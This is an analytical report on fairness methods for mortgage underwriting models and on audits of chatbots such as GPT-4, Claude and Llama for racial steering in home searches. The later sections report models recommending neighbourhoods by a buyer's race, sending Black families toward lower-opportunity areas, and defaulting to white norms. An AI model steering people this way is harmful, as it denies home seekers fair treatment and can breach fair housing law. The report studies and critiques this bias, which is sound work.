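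The study should have paid more attention to how the model closed the gap. In the nonlinear national model, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio together accounted for 78% of the estimated influence on predictions before the penalty and 65% after it. The influence of one sales channel, wholesale lending, rose from about 1% to 6%. Merrill and colleagues call the fairer model a small change from the baseline, but that description fits the linear version better. A model that doesn't use race as an input can narrow a racial gap only by using inputs that carry information about race, so the penalty may lead it to rely on proxies that narrow the gap. A lender would have to explain to a court why wholesale lending should have more influence on the predictions.

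The publicity claimed more than the study showed. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *New Report Outlines Method for Improving Mortgage Fairness* (2024) said such techniques "can eliminate bias", although the best national ratio was 0.85. Akinwumi said in the release that the study showed disparities could fall "without undercutting accuracy and profitability", but the team didn't measure profit. Kareem Saleh of FairPlay said approvals for Black and Hispanic buyers could rise by 5–13% "with no corresponding increase in risk". An unchanged AUC doesn't establish that, because it summarises a model's ranking of all borrowers, and the default rate among those just above the cut-off can still change.

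FairPlay has a commercial interest in the result because it sells this kind of training to lenders. Four of the study's seven authors worked there, and they built the models. NFHA's staff prepared the data and reviewed the code using PPM. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2023) had already said, when it announced the partnership's second year, that FairPlay would provide the methods and NFHA the review. NFHA's review was not independent because NFHA was also a partner and co-author. The Wells Fargo Foundation, which is linked to a large mortgage lender, helped fund the work.

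NFHA and FairPlay held a webinar on the findings the day after the release. Akinwumi's next paper on the subject examined a method that needs no special training, rather than repeating the experiment with declined applications.

### Searching across kinds of model

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. If each makes ten mistakes in a hundred applications, one might wrongly reject eight Black applicants and the other only three. Researchers call this "model multiplicity", and it is the main reason to expect that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists.

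In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to search for a less discriminatory model. A vertical search stays within one kind of model and varies its settings, for example by training hundreds of random forests. A horizontal search compares different kinds of model, such as random forests and logistic regressions. Samad and colleagues present the horizontal search as a first step that takes few resources, for lenders without the staff or computing power for a vertical search.

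Samad and colleagues choose between the candidate models using what Lee and Floridi called a relational approach in 2021. Lee and Floridi doubted that any single mathematical definition could settle whether a lending model is fair. They proposed comparing the available models on the aims that matter in a particular setting, so that the decision-maker has to face the trade-off openly. They tried this on HMDA data from 2011, and Samad and colleagues repeated it on data from 2021.

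The five types were:

- logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs;
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the majority decision among the five most similar applications;
- a decision tree, which splits applicants by a series of questions;
- naive Bayes, which treats each input as independent evidence;
- a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees.

Each model predicted whether a lender had approved or denied an application. Samad and colleagues then imagined a single lender with $1 billion, which approves the safest-looking applicants until the money runs out. They plotted each model's expected loan value, their measure of financial inclusion, against the share of Black applicants it denied. They plotted each model with and without race as an input, giving ten points to compare.

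| Aim | Best performer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, without demographic inputs | Random forest, with a median just above 67% |
| Expected loan value | Random forest without race |
| Fewest denials of Black applicants | Naive Bayes with race |
| A middle course | Decision tree or nearest neighbours, with race |

The random forest without race ranked first but had a higher denial rate for Black applicants. Naive Bayes had the lowest median accuracy when the models ran without demographic inputs. No model was clearly best on standard fairness measures either. The random forest had the largest gap between white and Black applicants in false positive rates (43 percentage points) but the smallest in how often its positive predictions were correct (3 points).

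Adding race to the models generally raised expected loan value and often lowered denials of Black applicants. Samad and colleagues think this suggests that including race can make some models fairer. Lenders can't use race this way, though, because including it in an underwriting model is disparate treatment. This rules out the model with the fewest denials of Black applicants, as well as the versions of both compromise candidates that performed well.

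The chart's two axes also measure less than their labels suggest. Expected value is the model's accuracy multiplied by the total repayment, so if every model lends the same $1 billion on the same terms, the ranking for "financial inclusion" is the same as the ranking for accuracy. The Black denial rate does not include a comparison with white applicants, so a model could lower it by approving more people of every race without changing the disparity.

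### Accuracy against past decisions

In this study, 67% accuracy means that the model matched lenders' past decisions 67% of the time. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* that HMDA data do not record whether borrowers repaid. The public version also omits the credit scores that lenders relied on, under a policy that the consumer bureau set out in the Federal Register (2019). The models in the horizontal search had applicants' incomes and neighbourhood details, but no credit scores, debt ratios or loan-to-value ratios.

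Samad and colleagues acknowledge that the public data don't show whether loans were repaid, so they follow Lee and Floridi in assuming that every approved loan was repaid and every denied one would have defaulted. This assumption undermines the purpose of the exercise. If lenders wrongly rejected creditworthy Black applicants in 2021, a model that corrects the mistake is scored as less accurate than one that repeats it.

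Better data exist, but outsiders can't easily get them. Elzayn and colleagues, three of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, matched a confidential version of HMDA to loan servicing records, which let them follow about 39 million mortgages. The 2024 study also had data on credit scores and actual delinquencies, so it measured underwriting accuracy against repayment, at least among people who got loans.

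### The limits of a search

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why good figures on existing data can't prove that a model is an LDA, which depends on how the model will perform on future applicants. For example, a rule could approve all and only the people in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it.

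This is a problem for horizontal searches. A developer can usually compare models of the same type by their results on representative data, but across types, a complex model may look better only because it has memorised more. Laufer and colleagues conclude that comparisons across types "cannot be conclusive". The objection is strongest in court, where nobody has fresh data left for a test. A lender can largely avoid the problem by setting some data aside before it starts. Samad and colleagues discuss the paper but don't answer this point. They also gave each model type one fixed group of settings, so some of the differences they found may come from the settings rather than the type.

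Laufer and colleagues give more reason to think LDAs exist. Suppose 90 of 100 white applicants and 80 of 100 Black applicants would repay. A perfect model approves only those applicants, which leaves a 10-point disparity. To remove it at the least cost, the lender would turn away 10 white applicants who would have repaid, and would still approve 160 of the 170 good borrowers. Accuracy and equal approval rates therefore conflict only for models that are already close to perfect, and mortgage models are far from that. The example assumes the lender knows who will repay, so it shows that there is room for improvement but not how to find it.

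Finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally infeasible, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a lender with full information could efficiently get very close to it. They also tried retraining a model up to 100 times and keeping the version with the smallest disparity. On a large income dataset, this reduced a random forest's disparity on new data by about one percentage point and slightly improved the model's usefulness. On a small German credit dataset, it made no significant difference. They chose each model on one set of data and measured it on another, a safeguard that the distribution matching study lacked.

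### When a model already underestimates risk

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from an online lender, poses a harder challenge to matching outcomes. Loans to Black borrowers earned an annual return of 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender appeared to charge Black borrowers too little for the risk.

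The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt a race-blind model from the same inputs. Their version underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. To check the lender itself, they compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate and found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. Adding race to the rebuilt model corrected the error, but doing so in practice would have been illegal, and it would have cut Black approvals by three percentage points and raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points.

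If a mortgage model makes the same error, distribution matching would probably make it worse. Elzayn and colleagues found that 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers in their matched data fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. A model that predicted identical distributions of risk for both groups would have to be wrong about at least one group. The penalty in the 2024 models pushes predictions toward identical distributions, though the models stopped well short of that. AUC wouldn't reveal the problem because it measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, not whether 5% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% default.

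The audit is not conclusive for mortgages because it covers only unsecured loans from one lender, relies on race inferred from names and addresses, and tests prices but not approvals. Still, Coots and colleagues cite research that found the same pattern in consumer credit scores, and the credit score accounted for more than half the estimated influence in the 2024 study's national underwriting models.

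Samad and colleagues, who were not replying to the audit, argue that fairness measures take the data as given, even though the data reflect generations of unequal access to credit and housing. That is a good reason not to attribute a default gap to the borrowers alone, but someone who gets a mortgage because a model underestimated their risk of default may still lose the home. Before using distribution matching, a lender could test for such underestimates by comparing predicted with actual defaults for each group, especially among the applicants whom only the new model would approve. Merrill and colleagues reported accuracy for all borrowers together, not for each group.

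## Testing chatbots for racial steering

A family with a fair mortgage offer can still miss out on homes if the person helping them search mentions only certain areas because of the family's race. This practice, called racial steering, can violate the Fair Housing Act even if nobody refuses to sell the family a home.

Steering is hard for a buyer to notice because the agent's suggestions can look like good advice, and the buyer doesn't see what the agent suggests to others. Fair housing groups therefore use paired testing. They send two testers, for example one Black and one white, to the same agent with similar finances and the same request, and compare the areas the agent suggests. Suggestions also vary for innocent reasons, so investigators look for a pattern over many pairs.

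Researchers can run the same test on a chatbot by changing one word of a prompt and repeating it thousands of times. For *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, So and colleagues sent 168,000 prompts to GPT-4 about renting or buying in ten large US cities. They found that GPT-4 steered home seekers by race and directed minority home seekers towards neighbourhoods with lower scores on an index of opportunity. They also found "default whiteness", meaning that when a prompt didn't mention race, the recommendations most resembled those for white people.

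Asking a model about its attitudes cannot replace this kind of test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a standard questionnaire on racism and also asked them to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that appeared less racist on the questionnaire tended to treat the two groups less equally.

### How the 2026 audit worked

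Hana Samad, Trung Lam, Christoph Mügge-Durum and Akinwumi, all of NFHA's Responsible AI Lab, extended Liu's method to seven models in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2 in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York.

The audit followed an earlier phase on property advertising. In *Assessing Sources of Bias*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2025) had seven models write descriptions of 800 homes and found that the tone stayed very positive whatever the prompt contained. NFHA describes those results as preliminary.

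For the steering audit, each prompt told the model to act as an experienced local estate agent and suggest five zip codes to a buyer moving from another state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. The team used three levels of prompt:

- **Race only:** the prompt gave no other information about the buyer.
- **Race and a preference:** the prompt added one of four preferences. Two described a home with a yard and garage, or a budget and a maximum commute. The other two used vaguer terms, with one family wanting good schools, safety and community, and another buyer wanting lively, walkable streets.
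- **Race, a preference and inferred priorities:** the prompt also told the model to infer two to four priorities, list them, and use them to choose the zip codes.

That makes nine prompt variants, one without a preference and four at each of the other levels. The team ran each variant 20 times for every identity and city:

4 identities × 4 cities × 9 variants × 20 runs = 2,880 runs per model

Seven models made 20,160 runs in all.

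### Turning recommendations into a score

The team calculated each zip code's probability of recommendation, which is its share of all the recommendations a model made to one kind of buyer. It then ranked the zip codes by that probability and by racial make-up, and compared the two rankings.

In an invented city with five zip codes, a chatbot names two of them in each of 20 runs, making 40 recommendations per buyer. The table shows how often it names each zip code, with the probability in brackets.

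| Zip code | Black residents | Black buyer | Buyer of unstated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12 (0.30) | 2 (0.05) |
| B | 60% | 14 (0.35) | 4 (0.10) |
| C | 30% | 4 (0.10) | 8 (0.20) |
| D | 10% | 8 (0.20) | 14 (0.35) |
| E | 5% | 2 (0.05) | 12 (0.30) |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a zip code's two ranks and n is the number of zip codes:

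ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

- Black buyer: the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.
- Buyer of unstated race: they add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.90.

A score of 1 means that the more Black residents a zip code has, the more often the chatbot names it, and −1 means the reverse. The word "Black" moved the score from −0.90 to 0.80, which is strong evidence of steering in this example.

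The score depends only on order, so it doesn't measure how much more often the chatbot named one area than another. If the chatbot had spread the Black buyer's recommendations almost evenly (10 for B, then 9, 8, 7 and 6 in the same order as before), ρ would still be 0.80.

To assess the recommendations, the team also gave each zip code an opportunity index that combines income, rent, home ownership, unemployment, poverty, public assistance and single motherhood. The team converts each measure to a z-score (its distance from the average in standard deviations), reverses the sign of measures such as poverty, and adds up the results. A zip code with income one standard deviation above average and poverty half a standard deviation above average would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on those two measures. Higher rent raises an area's score, which makes sense as a sign of demand but less so for a buyer on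 a tight budget.

### What the seven models recommended

The paper's appendix lists every statistically significant correlation between a zip code's share of residents from the buyer's own group and how likely the model was to recommend it. The table below counts these correlations. Each cell covers up to 28 results, one for each model in each city. "Towards" means the model favoured areas with more residents of the buyer's own group, and "away" means it favoured areas with fewer.

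| Buyer | Race only | With a preference | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 towards, 0 away | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards, 0 away |
| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
| White | 6 towards, 0 away | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards, 0 away |

The strongest results for Black buyers came from Los Angeles. With race alone in the prompt, the correlations there were 0.90 for Mistral, 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Claude, while each of the other cities had one significant result, between 0.37 and 0.55. Claude produced eight of the 17 results in which a model favoured Black areas for Black buyers, and DeepSeek produced none.

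Results were least consistent for Hispanic buyers. In New York, Grok favoured Hispanic areas for them when the prompt gave only their race (0.40) but disfavoured those areas when it also included a preference (−0.41). In Houston, every significant result for Hispanic buyers was negative, including Llama's −0.64 when the prompt included a preference.

Houston was also the only city where models steered Black buyers away from Black areas. Claude had favoured these areas when given only the buyer's race (0.55), but Llama (−0.24) and Grok (−0.41) steered away from them when also given a preference. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link between race and neighbourhood in Houston, though they don't test this.

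The clearest example of steering came from Chicago. GPT-4o and Claude directed Black families who wanted good schools, safety and community to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many with low opportunity scores. They mostly directed white families, Hispanic families and families of unstated race to the North Side, where scores were generally positive. This result is persuasive because the requests differed only in the family's race, as in a paired test. However, the evidence is a set of maps, without a statistical test of the difference.

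The team hoped that making a model state its priorities would reduce steering. For Black buyers it sometimes did. Claude's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago, but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. No results remained significant for Black buyers in Houston or Hispanic buyers in Chicago. For white buyers in Houston, Claude's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.68. According to the paper, this prompt also reversed the direction for Hispanic buyers in New York and Houston, but the appendix shows that the New York reversal was already present with a preference alone and that the Houston results were negative from the start.

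### How far to trust the correlations

The audit covers up to 252 same-race correlations (seven models, four cities, three groups and three prompt levels), and 63 were statistically significant. If no model had steered, about 13 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it probably explains some of the individual results.

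Samad and colleagues don't mention correcting for multiple tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a common method, limits the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher keeps. Applying it to the published p-values from the 252 tests leaves 23 of the 63 significant results. Nineteen of those show steering towards the buyer's own group, including seven for Black buyers. The other four are reversals, all for Hispanic buyers. Neither of Houston's reversals for Black buyers survives, so the paper has weak support for its claim that preferences reverse the direction of steering there.

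A bigger problem is that these tests compare each correlation with zero, whereas paired testing compares one buyer with another. Suppose a request for a yard and garage leads a model to recommend whiter areas to everyone. The white buyer's correlation will rise, even though the model has treated all buyers the same. The audit included buyers whose race was unstated for this reason, and its charts show their correlations, but the appendix doesn't test whether the gap between buyers is significant.

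In Houston, with inferred priorities, some models favoured whiter zip codes for Black and Hispanic buyers as well as for white ones. The paper calls this steering towards white-majority areas. The result could also mean that the models gave all three groups similar advice, which wouldn't be different treatment by race, though it might still neglect Black neighbourhoods.

Some of the largest correlations also come from very few zip codes. Mistral's 0.90 in Los Angeles has a p-value of 0.002, which implies that the calculation covered only about eight zip codes, presumably the ones Mistral named. A model that named the same five zip codes in every run would give each a probability of 0.20, leaving no differences to rank. Gemini's answers for white buyers varied so little in some cities that the team couldn't calculate a correlation, so the method can miss the narrowest recommendations.

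Samad and colleagues also acknowledge that a zip code can contain very different neighbourhoods, and that the results may not apply to a chatbot that searches live listings, because the team switched off internet access. Vendors have since replaced the models, so anyone relying on such a test would need to repeat it after each update, much as PPM's monitoring stage requires for a lending model.

The prompts also stated the buyer's race outright, while real users more often reveal it indirectly, through a name, writing style or details the chatbot has stored. In a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, cited in the medical audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias.

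### "Interpretive license"

Samad and colleagues attribute their findings to what they call interpretive license, a model's freedom to choose which places fit a buyer's stated wishes. A request for a safe area with a strong community doesn't identify a place, so the model has to interpret those words. If it interprets them differently for a Black family and a white one, it steers them by race, even though neither asked for an area with a particular racial make-up.

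This explanation fits the Chicago families well. It also fits the prompt about budget and commute, which produced little steering outside Houston, perhaps because a 30-minute drive leaves less to interpret. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models also favoured buyers' own groups when the prompt contained no preference to interpret. Those results would have a simpler explanation if the word "Black" makes certain zip codes more likely to appear.

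The paper has little direct evidence for choosing between the two. The team collected the terms in each model's justifications for its recommendations but left the analysis for later work. Comparing the models' explanations of "safe" to different buyers would be a good test of the idea.

### When the chatbot ranks a fixed list

Lo (2026), an independent researcher, found almost no effect of renters' identity in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, published in September. Lo gave three newer models (two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5) lists of 120 real New York rentals and asked for the best five for a renter with a set budget, number of bedrooms and maximum commute. Some requests included a name typical of white or Black Americans, others mentioned a housing voucher, and the rest gave no clue to the renter's identity.

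Using 150 invented renters, Lo tested whether these cues affected rent, commute, or how often the models broke the renter's limits or overlooked a better listing. After correction for multiple tests, 47 of 48 comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception favoured the renter: mentioning a voucher led Claude to recommend homes about $28 a month cheaper relative to the best available. Another 105 comparisons of the recommended neighbourhoods' income, rents and racial make-up showed no significant differences.

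Lo's result doesn't refute the audit, as Lo says. In the audit, a model chose zip codes using everything it had learned about a city, whereas in Lo's study it could choose only from the listings provided, which included rents and commutes. Steering may happen mainly when a model decides where to look. Newer training might also have reduced it, or a name in a signature might be a weaker cue than the words "Black homebuyer". Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

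The null result also has limits. The listings came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the market, and the recommended neighbourhoods had median household incomes near $158,000, compared with about $82,000 for a typical New York neighbourhood, so the models had less opportunity to send anyone to a poor area. Lo estimates that the study would have detected an effect on rent of about $350 a month but not one of $50.

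Lo proposes testing the same models with the same renters under three conditions: a fixed list, a list the model retrieves, and a free choice of neighbourhood. If steering appeared only in the last two, a housing website could reduce it by having ordinary software select the listings before a chatbot ranks them. Jung and colleagues used a design between those of the two studies, stating each user's race but restricting the model to 20 neighbourhoods per city. Repeating that test with the newer models would help separate the effect of the racial cue from that of the list.

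### Akinwumi's advice to estate agents

Akinwumi has spoken about this subject to people who use chatbots at work. Larsen (2026) reports in an August article, *The Fair Housing Question*, that Akinwumi drew on the audit in a webinar for the Wisconsin REALTORS Association. REALTOR Party describes an earlier hour-long talk on AI that he gave to about 500 estate agents in Charleston.

The audit doesn't support Akinwumi's general claim to the agents that "the more you tell the system, the worse it becomes" at racial steering. The number of significant results towards the buyer's own group was 17 with race alone, 17 with a preference and 16 with inferred priorities. It rose for white buyers, stayed about the same for Black buyers and fell sharply for Hispanic buyers. The total rises with added detail only if it includes the reversals. That rise is hard to interpret because the team ran four times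 as many prompts at each of the two more detailed levels, which makes small correlations easier to detect.

The advice on wording has better support. Akinwumi warned that phrases such as "good school" and "low crime area" can act as proxies for protected characteristics, and urged agents to find out how a model interprets them. The Chicago family prompt used similar language. The prompt that gave a budget and a commuting limit mostly didn't produce steering, so the kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount. An agent could reasonably replace "safe area" with specific requirements and omit the client's race. Omitting race would stop an explicit label from changing the answer, but if default whiteness persists, the chatbot may still overlook Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods for every client.

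Akinwumi also said that asking a model for its reasoning solves only part of the problem, which fits the uneven results of the inferred-priorities prompt. Agents remain responsible for what they pass on because, as Akinwumi put it, "your license does not transfer to the AI vendor". The Fair Housing Act already limits how an agent can turn a client's wishes into a list of places, and an agent who forwards a chatbot's list has adopted its choices. Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* gives the example of someone asking for a good neighbourhood for Latino families in Seattle. A chatbot might steer the buyer by naming mostly Latino areas or by naming neglected ones, while a trained agent should decline to answer and let the buyer research the question.

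In *Code, Community, and Environment*, a post in the newsletter datawumi, Akinwumi describes a demonstration at NFHA's 2026 conference. When workshop facilitators posed as a white home seeker and asked an AI search tool about New Orleans, it suggested only affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods and omitted historically Black ones of similar character. The tool used words such as "diversity" only for Black profiles. Akinwumi calls this consistent with the Lab's audit, and the white profile's results resemble the audit's findings for white buyers. But the audit didn't include New Orleans or live search, and the team hasn't analysed the words the audited models used. The post also doesn't say how many searches the facilitators ran, so the demonstration is more useful as an illustration than as further evidence.

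NFHA has built a practice tool for agents, according to RISMedia, which published Larsen's article. The user picks a location, a race, and whether the client is buying or renting. The tool writes a prompt for a chatbot, and the user judges whether the response is discriminatory and explains why. NFHA hopes to develop the tool into software that warns people about fair housing violations, and expects to publish a white paper on solutions within the next year. The exercise can teach agents to notice loaded language, but a single response seldom reveals steering. To detect steering, an agent would need to run the same request several times for clients of different races and compare the places the chatbot suggests.
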